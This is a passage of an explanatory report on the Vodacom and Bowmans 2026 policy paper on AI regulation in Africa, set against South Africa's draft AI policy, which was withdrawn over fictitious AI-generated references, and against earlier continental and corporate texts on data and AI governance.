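# The Vodacom and Bowmans Policy Paper on AI Regulation in Africa

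## Vodacom, Bowmans and African AI policy up to 2025

In October 2026 the telecoms company Vodacom Group and the law firm Bowmans published a policy paper, *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Africa: A Principles-based Framework for Responsible Regulation*. News sites carried the release from 21 October. Gibson (2026), in *AI governance in Africa must reflect the continent’s realities*, reports that Vodacom and Bowmans argue that African countries can learn from foreign AI rules but should shape their own, phase them in and align them across borders. On the same day van Rooyen (2026), in *Vodacom pitches a lighter AI rulebook as Pretoria redraws its policy*, summarised the paper as a case for lighter rules than the European Union's. Much of the argument predates the paper, and Vodacom had been making parts of it since 2022, at first about data and only later about AI.

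### The two authors

Vodacom, a subsidiary of the British group Vodafone, is a South African mobile operator listed on the Johannesburg stock exchange. It operates in eight African markets, according to Telecompaper's *Vodacom Group and African Union Commission discuss developing digital infrastructure and AI*. These include South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Tanzania, the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), Mozambique and Lesotho. Mawson (2026) reported in *Vodacom hits 250m subscribers as earnings climb 26%* that the group had 250 million customers at the end of September 2026, 11.8% more than a year earlier, and aims to reach 275 million by 2030. About 108 million of them use its financial services, such as the mobile money system M-Pesa. These services brought in R15.9 billion of the group's R102.5 billion revenue over six months, so Vodacom answers to financial regulators as well as telecoms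 regulators.

The group's business has been shifting away from South Africa, its home country. It raised its stake in Safaricom, Kenya's largest operator, from 35% to 55% with effect from 30 June 2026, according to Odendaal's *Vodacom reports growth as Safaricom acquisition unlocks a new phase* (2026). An appeal over the deal was still pending in Kenya in November, according to The Rio Times' *Vodacom Profit Rises 25.7% on Safaricom Deal* (2026). Davison's *Vodacom reports strong first quarter* (2026) reported that service revenue grew 32.8% in Egypt and 2% in South Africa in the quarter to June. A company operating in several countries has a commercial reason to want similar rules in each, because its lawyers and engineers have to handle every difference between national laws separately. Vodacom is fairly open about this kind of interest in *Public policy*, the statement of aims on its website,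 where it seeks closer work with governments and regulators "to create the best conditions for the industry".

Ayman Essam, Vodacom's chief external affairs officer, speaks for the company in the release. In July 2026 he had met Lerato Mataboge, the African Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, to discuss digital infrastructure and AI.

Bowmans is an African commercial law firm, and its partner Kate Paterson speaks for it in the release. The firm sells advice on AI strategy and policy design, procurement, contracts, workplace use, dealings with regulators and disputes. On 13 August 2026 the South African Artificial Intelligence Association, an industry body with over 4,800 members, announced that Bowmans had joined its advisory board. According to that announcement, Polity's *SA AI Association welcomes pre-eminent African law firm, Bowmans, to Advisory Board* (2026), South Africa's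 communications minister, Solly Malatsi, had also put a Bowmans lawyer, Heather Irvine, on the independent panel that reviews the country's AI policy during its drafting. Her appointment probably matters more than the advisory board seat. It meant that when the paper came out, Bowmans had a lawyer advising the state on its AI policy and was publishing proposals with a company that the policy would affect. Specialist lawyers often work on both sides of a new field, and this doesn't make the proposals wrong, but readers should know about it.

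### Strategies, policies and laws

Much of the writing on African AI governance uses "strategy", "policy" and "regulation" loosely, though the differences determine who has to do what. *What is AI Governance?*, from the Global Center on AI Governance, uses "governance" as the umbrella term for laws, strategies, policies and even a company's own code of conduct, and "regulation" only for legal instruments that rest on binding law.

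A strategy sets out what a government wants from AI, by when, and which ministries will do the work. A policy states the principles and priorities that later laws are supposed to follow. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes South Africa's Draft Policy of April 2026 this way, as a set of national principles and guidelines that will inform legislation but are not yet binding. A law comes from a parliament, or from a regulator using powers that a parliament gave it, and is enforceable. A company can ignore a strategy without legal consequences, but it would be unwise to ignore a policy because it is the best available forecast of the law.

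Regional bodies also adopt model laws. The Southern African Development Community (SADC) adopted a Model Law on Data Protection in 2013. It has legal force only in countries whose parliaments enact its contents.

Some binding rules are principles-based, meaning they state an aim and leave the means largely open. Suppose a law requires any bank that uses software to decide on loans to treat applicants fairly and to be able to prove it. One bank might test the software for bias every month, another might send every refusal to a human loan officer, and both could comply. The great advantage of such a rule is that it still applies when technology changes. The drawback is that neither bank can be certain it has done enough until a regulator or court confirms it.

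Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. A spam filter might carry no duties, while software that reads X-rays would need testing, records and a doctor's supervision before a hospital could use it. This requires a risk classification, which is an agreed way to sort uses by risk, and the EU's AI Act is the best-known law built on one. Mondaq's *Why you need to engage and comment on the draft South Africa* describes the Draft Policy as taking this approach, with systems classified by level of risk and strict protections for critical infrastructure and other high-risk uses.

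A country can combine risk-based and principles-based regulation, with the risk class deciding which duties apply and broad principles stating what those duties are. Vodacom and Bowmans use "principles-based" in their title, but they also ask African countries to agree on common risk classifications, so their proposal combines the two.

### The 2022 white paper on data

On 2 August 2022 Vodacom and AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, launched a white paper on the movement of data between countries. Its full title begins *Enabling policy frameworks for digital and data services for expanded economic growth*, and it focuses on the SADC region. The South African law firm Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr wrote it under a mandate from Vodacom to inform regulators and policymakers. As in 2026, a telecoms company and a law firm were addressing governments, but in 2022 a public body of the African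 Union also put its name to the paper. AUDA-NEPAD's *Enabling Digital and Data Services for Expanded Economic Growth and Development* lists the launch panel as an official from Ghana's data protection commission, one from AUDA-NEPAD, a manager from Amazon's cloud business AWS and a policy manager from Vodafone.

Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr starts from the view that African economies lose money when data cannot move, and identifies three barriers. The first is data localisation, a legal duty to store or process data in the country where it was collected. Strict rules keep all data in the country, others let some data go abroad if a copy stays behind, and the mildest apply only to certain sectors. Governments say they impose these rules to shelter domestic firms from large foreign competitors, protect privacy, guard against foreign surveillance and keep data within reach of their own courts.

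The white paper sets the costs of localisation against these reasons. One study it cites found that localisation raises the price of hosting data by 30 to 60%. Another, from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, estimated that open data flows could add up to 2.6% to South Africa's GDP, compared with up to 0.9% for Indonesia and 0.5% for Brazil. The GSMA figures are upper limits from an industry body with an interest in the result, and they cover only networks of connected devices. The most prominent estimate, a 10.1% gain in world GDP over a decade, covers all cross-border data activity worldwide, so it can't be used to work out what a country such as Mozambique would gain by repealing one rule.

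The security argument against localisation is also weaker than it seems, because it applies mainly to countries with only one or two data centres. Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr argues that localisation forces all data into one place, which rules out "sharding", the practice of spreading a database's rows over many servers so that no single breach exposes everything. But a localisation law confines data to a country, which may have many data centres.

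Vodacom itself had a stake in rules on where data is kept. In August 2019, for example, the Bank of Tanzania ordered licensed banks and financial institutions, including mobile money operators, to place either their primary or their backup data centre in Tanzania.

The second barrier is the lack of adequacy decisions. Many data protection laws allow personal data to leave the country only if the destination protects it about as well, and an adequacy decision is an official finding that it does. By July 2022 the EU had issued them for 14 countries and territories, none of them African. South Africa and Angola had adequacy tests in their own laws but had not yet named any country that passed.

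Vodacom's white paper describes this barrier as "strict adequacy requirements", while the company's launch announcement, carried by Benamara (2022) in *Vodacom Group Reiterates the Role of Regulatory Policies in the African Digital*, calls the requirements or decisions "unclear and underused". The first problem would call for loosening the rules and the second for getting regulators to apply them. The detail in the white paper mostly supports the second reading. Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr concludes that the benefits of adequacy decisions far outweigh their drawbacks and complains chiefly that they come slowly. The firm praises a bill in Eswatini that would automatically treat any country that had adopted the SADC Model Law as adequate, so the regulator would not have to examine each one.

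The third barrier is that terms are not standardised across laws. "Data subject" covers both people and companies in South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA), but only people in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A business that complies fully with the GDPR can therefore still break South African law.

The white paper takes most of its remedies from outside Africa. It recommends the certification scheme run by APEC, the forum of Pacific-rim economies. Nine economies had joined the scheme. An outside assessor checks a company's privacy practices against a common set of rules, and other companies can then send it data without having to assess its country's law as a whole. African states could build their own version under the African Continental Free Trade Area, which took effect in 2019. Other models are the 2020 digital trade agreement between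 Singapore and Australia, and Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty. Africa's regional economic communities would harmonise the rules among their members.

The white paper proposes that regulators write the certification standards with firms that operate in several African countries, as Vodacom does, to draw on their technical experience. The country chapters are also relevant to Vodacom's business. It has networks in four of the six countries they cover (the DRC, Mozambique, Tanzania and Lesotho), and the advice to the DRC warns that separate data rules for each sector would burden a telecoms company that also offers mobile money.

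In the white paper, Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr calls for more data protection law and wants it to be uniform across countries. The firm blames slow and weak legislation for public distrust of digital services, recommends that countries without a data protection authority set one up, and advises the DRC to make its authority independent of ministers. The white paper mentions AI only in passing, as one of the technologies whose benefits inconsistent national rules would put at risk.

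### Two articles on AI in 2024

By early 2024 chatbots had made AI a public issue, and Vodacom's executives began to address it directly. Taki Netshitenzhe, director of external affairs for Vodacom South Africa, wrote on 12 February 2024 that each country should encourage responsible AI according to its own cultural, social and economic conditions. *Balancing the AI scales* (Netshitenzhe, 2024) describes the dangers of leaked personal data, copyright problems, racial and gender stereotypes in profiling, and disinformation in a year of many elections. Netshitenzhe thought the absence of comprehensive regulation had made some people distrust anything that uses AI, but did not choose between self-regulation and government regulation. Netshitenzhe asked that neither stifle innovation and offered Vodacom's internal guidelines on generative AI as an example of self-regulation. By October 2026 the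 company had changed its position. The release assigns oversight and accountability to public institutions, with the private sector supplying practical expertise.

Mosa Thekiso, then Vodacom Group's acting head of regulatory and public policy, came much closer to the 2026 paper. TechCentral published Thekiso's article *Africa must take its own approach to responsible AI* on 28 August 2024, and Vodacom's website carries the text as *Why Africa needs to take its own approach to responsible AI*. Thekiso accepts that Africa can look to the EU and others for good practice, but argues for a separate approach because foreign AI rules were too new to offer many lessons and because Africa's cultural values, development goals and regulatory systems are different.

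The first reason weakens with every year that foreign rules are in use. The second is stronger, but cultures, goals and legal systems also differ between Lesotho and Egypt, so the same reasoning would support 50-odd separate national rulebooks. Thekiso wants the continent to reach a "unified stance" and to ease the movement of data across borders. Anyone arguing for African rules has to explain which differences should count and which should give way to uniformity, and the 2024 article doesn't do this. The answer in 2026 is common principles, terms and risk classes, with room for each country to adjust.

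Thekiso also argues that the many African states that lacked robust data protection rules should strengthen them first, because AI models depend on data. AI regulation itself should then prioritise human rights, transparency in automated decisions, privacy and cybersecurity. Thekiso adds that African authorities can hold a local AI industry to account more easily than they can track foreign companies, an enforcement argument that Vodacom's other texts of 2022 to 2024 don't make.

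The table sets the main claims in the 2026 release against these earlier texts.

| Claim in October 2026 | Where Vodacom had made it before |
|---|---|
| African countries should shape their own AI rules | Netshitenzhe, for each country separately; Thekiso, for the continent |
| Countries should share terms and principles | Vodacom in 2022, for data protection law |
| Regional economic communities should help align rules | Vodacom in 2022 |
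| Data should move more easily across borders | Vodacom in 2022; Thekiso |
| Human rights should come first | Thekiso |
| Companies should contribute practical expertise | Vodacom in 2022, for certification schemes |
| Rules should arrive in phases as institutions gain capacity | Only in outline: see below |
| Countries should share risk classifications for AI | No earlier version in these texts |

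The idea of phases has two forerunners. Thekiso advised fixing data protection first, and in the 2022 white paper on trade agreements, Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr recommended minimum standards for every member, with further tiers of obligations based on each country's level of development. Nobody at Vodacom seems to have applied this to AI before 2026.

In 2022, the white paper largely advised adapting what Singapore, APEC and Europe had already built, and did not call for home-grown rules. That call came in 2024, the same year the African Union and South Africa's government produced their own AI documents.

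### The Continental AI Strategy and South Africa's framework

The African Union published its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy is not legally binding. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) describes it as a call to action to the member states. The African Union wants them to draw up national AI strategies and governance rules, invest in skills, data and computing, and cooperate with one another. According to DLA Piper, Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia are among the few that have adopted national AI policies. Thekiso understandably welcomed the strategy a month after it appeared, since it gave Vodacom's call for an African approach the backing of the continent's main political body.

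Companies have no duties under it. When the law firm Clifford Chance (2024) explained to businesses what the continent's AI plans meant for them, it could only advise them, for instance, to identify the harms their AI might cause and to draw up principles that suit the people their systems serve.

The African Union did not have a single position on AI policy either. AUDA-NEPAD, Vodacom's partner in 2022, produced a separate white paper, *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa*. The Press Council's *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework*, a commentary on South Africa's plans, recommends both documents as references and directs readers to a journalist's essay on the politics between the two initiatives and their funders.

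South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies followed in August 2024 with a National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework. The framework was not yet a policy. It listed the headings under which the department meant to write one, including skills, digital infrastructure, fairness and human control of AI, and asked for comment. The state still had to turn these headings into a policy and then, perhaps, into law. The Press Council's commentary pointed to a problem that no AI rule would solve. Surveys by the research institute Research ICT Africa had found deep demand-side barriers that keep people from meaningful use of the internet, and so from most uses of AI.

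Vodacom and the South African government had fairly similar views on how to regulate AI. In the official notice that accompanied the later Draft Policy, the government explains that a general national policy cannot cover every aspect of AI, and that its main purpose is to identify core principles to guide each sector. This is close to the principles-based approach that Vodacom and Bowmans would recommend in October 2026.

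Existing rules still applied to companies using AI. A South African firm that fed customer records into an AI system in 2024 had to obey POPIA, whatever the framework contained, and a bank in Tanzania had to obey its central bank's order on data centres. But South Africa had no law written for AI. The department then dealt with submissions about the framework and consulted within government, and both informed the Draft Policy of 2026, according to Fasken's *South Africa publishes draft national artificial intelligence policy for public comment* (2026).

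## South Africa's draft AI policy of April 2026 and its withdrawal

South Africa's government took 20 months to turn the headings of its 2024 framework into a draft policy. Cabinet approved the text at two sittings, on 25 March and 1 April 2026, and the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published the *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) in the Government Gazette on 10 April. The public had until 10 June to comment, but the minister withdrew the draft after 16 days because its reference list contained works that did not exist. The draft is still the most detailed account of how the government of Vodacom's home country meant to regulate AI before Vodacom and Bowmans published their own proposals.

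### What the department proposed

The 32 submissions on the framework included those of the Banking Association of South Africa and the City of Cape Town. The department called the draft a "point of departure" and deliberately left much of the wording open so that industry and specialists could help define the terms. The draft's vision was "AI for inclusive economic growth, job creation, cost reduction, and a developing Africa". It prioritised education, healthcare and agriculture, and treated public administration as a means of advancing all three.

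Much of the 86-page document is about things other than regulation. The department wanted AI teaching from primary school onwards, shared supercomputers, wider internet access, tax breaks and a fund for startups, and translation software for all 12 official languages.

The regulatory part of the draft policy set out six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Some carried fairly concrete duties for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work, whether or not they built it. A deployer would have to name an official or entity answerable for the system and tell people in plain language when an automated decision affected them. In high-risk uses such as credit scoring, it would also have to give a "sufficient" explanation of the result. Critical decisions would need human oversight.

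The department sorted AI uses into unacceptable, high, medium and low risk, and planned to write rules for the most dangerous first. Its examples of high-risk uses included software that controls water systems or power grids and software that makes decisions about consumers. But it did not define any of the four classes or list any unacceptable uses. A company could guess from the draft that its loan-scoring software was high-risk, but could not tell whether the government meant to ban any of its products.

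The department also left the type of regulation open. Under the heading "option", it advocated principles-based regulation "rather than prescriptive rules", "guardrails" that set outer limits and leave organisations free inside them, and a "Just AI" approach aimed at redressing inequality. Legislation for particular sectors and a licence for high-risk AI, which is a highly prescriptive measure, were also options. So the principles-based rules that Vodacom and Bowmans recommended in October were already among the government's options.

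### Would there be a new regulator?

Commentators gave conflicting accounts of who would enforce the draft policy. TechCabal's *South Africa chose flexibility over control in its new AI policy* (2026), published on 9 April, described a model with "no super-regulator", in which existing agencies would supervise AI in their own sectors and the new coordinating bodies could only advise. A day later, Bowmans's *South Africa* (2026) listed an AI Regulatory Authority, an ombudsperson and an insurance fund among the proposals. So did Burger-Smidt's *Speak now or forever hold your peace*, written for the law firm Werksmans.

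The gazette confirms what the lawyers said. One of the draft's six objectives includes creating an AI Regulatory Authority, and the draft lists the authority among seven bodies that the policy would establish.

| Proposed body | Its task |
|---|---|
| National AI Commission or Office | Coordinate policy and its implementation |
| AI Ethics Board | Enforce ethical governance on bias, privacy and fairness |
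| AI Regulatory Authority | Monitor compliance, audit systems and issue certificates |
| AI Ombudsperson Office | Let people challenge AI-driven decisions and obtain redress |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate people harmed by AI when liability is hard to determine |
| National AI Safety Institute | Advance safety research and write guidelines |
| Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre | Track the efficiency of public services |

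The monitoring centre would only use AI, while the other six would all help govern it. The department did not say, however, that the Regulatory Authority could fine a company or order it to switch off a system.

TechCabal was probably describing an older version. It dated its text to 24 October 2024 and named two main bodies, a National AI Coordination Office and an AI Advisory Council, that do not appear in the gazette under those names. Its reading also matched the government's public statements. In October 2025 an official, Sondlo, said the policy would involve no legislation, as Daily Maverick (2025) reported. As late as February 2026, Baker McKenzie told clients in *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026) that the government had opted for several sectoral regulators instead of a single AI regulator.

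TechCabal was also right that the existing regulators would stay. The department left data privacy to the Information Regulator, fairness in digital markets to the Competition Commission, and AI in financial technology to the financial regulators. It gave the most new work to ICASA, which regulates broadcasters and telecoms companies, including Vodacom. ICASA would oversee the ethical use of AI in telecoms, including in network management and advertising, and would require licensees to assess the impact of their high-risk algorithms.

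The draft combined two designs, a central regulator and a network of sectoral ones, but did so inconsistently. The new AI regulator is called an "Authority" in the objectives and a "Council" a few pages later. The department also planned a National AI Regulatory Forum to coordinate oversight, but its list of seven members, which included ICASA and the Reserve Bank, omitted the new AI regulator.

If a bank's software unfairly turned down loan applicants from one part of Cape Town, the financial regulators would be responsible for the bank's use of AI, the Information Regulator for the applicants' data and the Human Rights Commission for bias. The AI Regulatory Authority could audit the software for fairness, which the Ethics Board was also responsible for. Applicants could go to the ombudsperson and, if nobody could work out who was liable, to the superfund. The department did not say which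 body would act first or whose finding would prevail.

### The false references

On 25 April 2026 the news outlet News24 published an article by Brederode and Moser headlined "Govt used fake, made-up research for SA's AI policy", according to the citation in *Call for comments on and withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National*. Mzekandaba (2026) later reported in *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* that News24 had found several of the academic journals cited in the draft policy to be "completely fictitious". As many as six references were hallucinated, meaning that an AI system had invented them. DLA Piper put the share at 10% or more of the academic sources listed.

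Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft the next day, a Sunday, in a statement on X. Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* reproduces the statement in full. Malatsi confirmed that the sources were fictitious and rejected the idea that this was "a mere technical issue", since it had damaged the credibility of the whole draft. He thought someone had most likely included AI-generated citations without checking them. He promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality control, and by late May the department had suspended two officials while it investigated.

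While Malatsi's explanation covers only the citations, DLA Piper took the false references as a sign that AI tools had generated the policy itself. That is possible, but invented citations are weak evidence for it, because an official could have written the whole text by hand and then asked a chatbot to fill out the bibliography.

Many people had a chance to catch the problem. Before the draft reached Cabinet, an official told MPs that all five government clusters, the groups of ministries that coordinate policy, had agreed to send it there, ITWeb reported. Cabinet then approved it. Malatsi told Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, that he had been giving the department "very, very robust" feedback since the first draft. Reviewers argued about the proposals but skipped the reference list, as the quotation in Whitehead's (2026) headline, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*,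 shows. Anyone could have found the problem there by looking up a few titles.

The lapse matters for AI rules in general because the Draft Policy relied heavily on human oversight. Malatsi said in his statement that it proved the need for vigilant humans. But people were involved at every stage and many approved the AI system's output, so a rule that only required human approval would not have helped. Someone needed the specific job of checking the sources, and needed to know that AI had supplied them, which nobody had disclosed. According to Reuters (2026), Malatsi acknowledged to MPs on 26 May that there had been a "massive oversight" and a lack of disclosure about the use of AI in compiling the references.

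Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, after the political decision had been made, so that the policy could be reworked to set national standards on the ethical use of AI, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). ITWeb reported that the gazette notice formally withdrawing the draft was dated 12 June, two days after the original deadline for comments.

### Criticism of the proposals themselves

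Malatsi also told MPs that, until the references came to light, a reasonable part of the draft's substance "had not been widely contested". This is a weak defence, because the public had had 16 days of a two-month comment period and lawyers were already contesting much of the draft.

Burger-Smidt objected most strongly to the number of institutions, arguing that seven new bodies on top of the existing regulators would invite overlap and turf disputes, and that South Africa might end up with impressively named bodies that lacked money, staff and political independence. The loan example suggests that the concern about overlap was justified. The department could say little in reply about cost because it had left the design and funding of the institutions for later. DLA Piper asked who would pay for the superfund, presumed that taxpayers would, and doubted that strained public finances could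 support it. The department modelled the fund on South Africa's Road Accident Fund, which compensates people injured on the roads.

Burger-Smidt's second complaint was that the department had borrowed the EU AI Act's risk vocabulary without its substance. The EU attaches binding definitions, checks and penalties to its risk classes, while the Draft Policy left the definitions to future regulations and sector strategies. Businesses would be "in limbo" until these arrived. The department would presumably reply that it had promised a starting point for consultation and that detailed definitions go out of date quickly, but it could still have named a few uses it meant to forbid.

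The draft was also weak on privacy. POPIA, South Africa's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated means. Burger-Smidt considers this provision narrow and faulted the department for citing it without explaining how it would work alongside people's other rights. The department also endorsed data minimisation, which means collecting no more personal data than a purpose requires, while calling for a national effort to build large datasets for AI. Burger-Smidt pointed out that it never reconciled the two. The conflict is starker in one paragraph of the gazette, which begins by declaring that "non-private" data must be a public good and in the next sentence claims the same status for "local personal data".

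DLA Piper was concerned instead that the department treated AI mainly as something to govern and too little as an industry to build. It thought the draft gave AI developers limited guidance on how the state would support their models, computing power and infrastructure. This criticism is only partly fair, because the department did propose an AI Innovation Fund, tax credits, grants of computing time, accelerators for startups and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms could test products under supervision. But it attached no budget to any of them, so a startup could not have planned around them.

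The law firms' requests for a new draft overlapped more than their complaints did. DLA Piper wanted the government to:

- give AI developers firmer support and incentives
- use existing laws and regulators wherever possible, to avoid duplicate rules
- write any new requirements clearly, with help from both AI and legal experts
- verify AI-generated information as a basic part of good governance
- bring in private partners to build infrastructure, with procurement fast enough to allow it.

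Before the withdrawal, Burger-Smidt urged businesses to use the comment period to press for clearer risk definitions, sharper data protection duties and stronger individual rights over automated decisions. Burger-Smidt and DLA Piper both wanted rules that a company could follow, but they differed on how strict those rules should be. DLA Piper warned several times about over-regulation, while Burger-Smidt thought the draft risked entrenching weaker protection than British or EU law gives.

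Fasken expected the policy's general direction to survive, because the 2024 framework remained in place and would shape the next draft. The layout of the Draft Policy supports this expectation. All 24 of its footnotes come before the list of objectives, and the chapters on institutions, risk classes and regulation have none. The department could therefore delete every false reference without changing its regulatory proposals. However, it had also cited no research in those chapters to show that South Africa needed, for instance, an AI ombudsperson.

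### The redraft up to October 2026

In May Malatsi appointed a panel of seven experts to review the withdrawn text. Its chair is Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand. Mzekandaba lists the other members as Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa and the University of Cape Town, a national planning commissioner, a cybersecurity specialist from the state research council CSIR, and two lawyers. One of the lawyers is Heather Irvine, co-head of Bowmans' technology sector. Nobody on the list comes from ICASA, the Information Regulator or the financial regulators, although the April draft's design depended on them.

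The panel assesses whether the policy positions are sound, names sections to revise, expand or remove, and recommends real sources to replace the invented ones. An internal team at the department then redrafts the document, and the panel gives a final opinion on whether the result reflects its recommendations. Irvine therefore has a say in what the panel recommends but does not write the policy.

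By July the redraft seemed to be moving back towards the lighter model that officials had described before April. *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that the government would provide guidelines and leave individual sectors to write their own AI strategies. The April draft had also included sector strategies, so how radical the change is depends on what happens to the new central bodies. At the end of October, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the department would not publish the text until Cabinet approved it for comment.

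In May the department planned to send the new draft to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027. By September, Malatsi was promising only to get it to Cabinet by the end of the financial year, 31 March 2027. If the public again gets 60 days to comment, the government could hardly finish the policy before June 2027. Mawson (2026) reported in *SA's AI policy moves to comment phase* that Cabinet had originally expected to implement it in the financial year beginning in April 2027.

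The drafting team was working towards a deadline of 30 November 2026, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). News sites carried the Vodacom and Bowmans release 40 days before the deadline, while the department was still writing.

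## What the October 2026 paper proposes

Besides phasing in AI rules and aligning them across borders, Vodacom and Bowmans want African governments to ground the rules in human rights, apply seven further principles and adapt them to African conditions. This account is based on the release, as Gibson published it, and on press reports.

The press reports stressed different things. Whitehead (2026), in *Vodacom and Bowmans Call for African-Shaped, Phased Approach to AI Regulation*, emphasised the continent's own economic circumstances. Telecompaper's *Vodacom Group calls for African-centric AI governance to reflect continental realities* reported that the company had called for the "urgent establishment" of African frameworks. In TechCentral, van Rooyen used the phrase "a lighter rulebook than the EU's". This is a fair inference, since Vodacom and Bowmans want rules that support innovation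 and start gradually, but the release does not mention the EU and contains no explicit request for fewer duties.

### Human rights and seven principles

The release bases AI governance on the "protection and promotion of human rights, fundamental freedoms, and human dignity" at every stage of a system's life, from design and training to use and retirement. This would put duties on the companies that build AI models as well as on deployers such as banks and hospitals. Many of the builders are in the United States, China or Europe. The legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u point out in Stuff's *AI regulation in Africa* (2026) that large technology companies like these collect African users' data with little accountability to African regulators. The release does not explain how an African state would enforce the duties on companies based abroad.

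This foundation is not specific to Africa. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, list it among the early sets of principles that came before today's AI laws. The Recommendation's first value is respect for, and protection and promotion of, human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity, which is almost the wording of the release. All seven of the release's principles (transparency, accountability, human oversight, fairness, privacy, security and proportionality) are also among UNESCO's ten. African states belong to UNESCO and helped adopt the text, so Vodacom and Bowmans can reasonably use it, but the African element of their proposal has to come from something other than the principles.

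One possible source is the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a treaty that already binds nearly every state on the continent. Mujib Jimoh, whose article Yilma and Wodajo introduce, examines how the Charter could support "fair AI" through equality, non-discrimination and inclusion. Jimoh finds enforcement difficult and wants a stronger role for the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the Charter. The Charter protects peoples as well as individuals, so a language community might use it to challenge a company that trains a commercial model on the community's recordings without paying. That would be much harder under a law that recognises only individual data subjects. The release mentions neither the Charter nor the Commission.

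Proportionality is the most ambiguous of the seven principles. In UNESCO's text, it means that people who use AI may not go further than a legitimate aim requires. For example, a school shouldn't use face recognition to take attendance if a paper register would do. Companies more often apply the word to regulators, meaning that the burden of a rule should match the harm it prevents. Under that reading, the school might be allowed to use face recognition, and the regulator would have to justify any paperwork it required. The release lists the principle without defining it, so any government that adopted it would have to choose between the two meanings.

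### What a concrete duty would look like

The release does not turn any of the seven principles into a duty, because it has no rule stating who must do what, by when, and with what penalty for failing.

South Africa's Draft Policy went slightly further on human oversight. According to DLA Piper, it required that a person be able to intervene in an AI system's decision or override it. The department still left open how fully a company must explain a decision, who would audit the system, who would be liable and what the penalties would be.

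A complete rule for mobile loans might let customers ask for a human review when software refuses them a loan. The lender would have three working days to finish the review, and the reviewer would need the customer's data and the authority to grant the loan. The lender would also record every outcome so that a regulator could check whether the oversight was real. If reviewers upheld every one of 10,000 refusals in a year, they were probably approving the software's decisions without examining them, much as South African officials approved a reference list that nobody had checked.

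On accountability, Baker McKenzie told clients that organisations stay responsible for AI-driven decisions, however automated the process. If a parliament wrote this into law, a lender could not answer a customer's complaint by blaming the foreign supplier of its scoring software. The lender could still sue the supplier under their contract, but the customer would not have to find out who wrote the code.

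An opinion piece in TechCabal, *Why Africa cannot afford to import its AI governance frameworks*, illustrates the issue of fairness with a credit-scoring model validated in the United Kingdom. The model contains assumptions about financial behaviour that may not hold in Lagos or Accra. The writer wants governance frameworks to require local validation, community consultation and audits that take the local context into account.

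Local validation is hard because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The lender could find out by lending small sums to a random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it then estimates that the model would refuse 300 of every 1,000 market traders who repay, but only 100 of every 1,000 salaried workers who repay. A fairness rule would have to specify whether that gap is acceptable and, if it isn't, how soon the lender must close it.

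Nigeria's proposed National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill is much more specific than the paper. According to TechCabal, high-risk AI would need a licence, audits and an annual impact assessment, especially in finance, government services and surveillance. Companies can tell from this roughly what to budget for. A framework for 50-odd countries can't set deadlines and thresholds, but somebody still has to write those details. Companies and consumer groups will probably disagree mostly about them, since few people oppose general principles such as fairness.

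### Adapting rules to local conditions

The release lists five conditions that AI rules should reflect: limited infrastructure, varying digital literacy, language diversity, informal economies and unequal access to technology. Vodacom and Bowmans consider this critical for public trust and for spreading the benefits of AI. These conditions are the most distinctive part of their proposal because they could change what a law requires, but the release does not develop any of them.

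Informal work is the clearest case. AI4D's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Africa* (2024) puts informal workers at more than 80% of employment in Africa. More than half of the residents of African cities live in informal settlements, and national databases tend to miss both groups. The EU's AI Act requires the training data of high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative of the people the systems will be used on. If an African parliament copied this rule, a developer could show that its data closely matched official statistics even if the data included almost nothing about street traders. Many informal workers are women, so the same gap can also hide gender bias. A local version of the rule would have to require evidence from outside the official records, such as new surveys or mobile money histories, which Vodacom holds in large numbers through M-Pesa.

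Languages cause a similar problem. Felicity Mulford, Nuhu Ibrahim and Riza Batista-Navarro studied the use of AI to detect and generate hate speech in Ethiopia. According to Yilma and Wodajo's summary, they found that large language models are limited in languages with few digital resources, and that gaps in Ethiopia's AI policy leave users at risk of harm online. Models have been improving quickly, so a sensible rule would require tests instead of assuming failure. It might require a company to test its system in every language it sells the service in. For an operator in eight countries, this could easily mean dozens of tests.

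Digital literacy and unequal access mostly affect how companies communicate. A lender can technically satisfy a transparency rule by stating on a web page that software decides on loans, but a customer with a basic phone may never see it. The rule could instead require a voice call or text message in the customer's language and a complaints desk in a shop. Infrastructure matters more for human oversight. If the law requires a distant doctor to confirm every AI reading of an X-ray, a rural clinic has to stop work whenever its connection fails, so the rule needs an exception or a fallback.

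Most of these adjustments would add to companies' duties, so rules that reflect local conditions could be heavier than the EU's in some respects, despite what TechCentral suggests.

### The roles of government, industry and civil society

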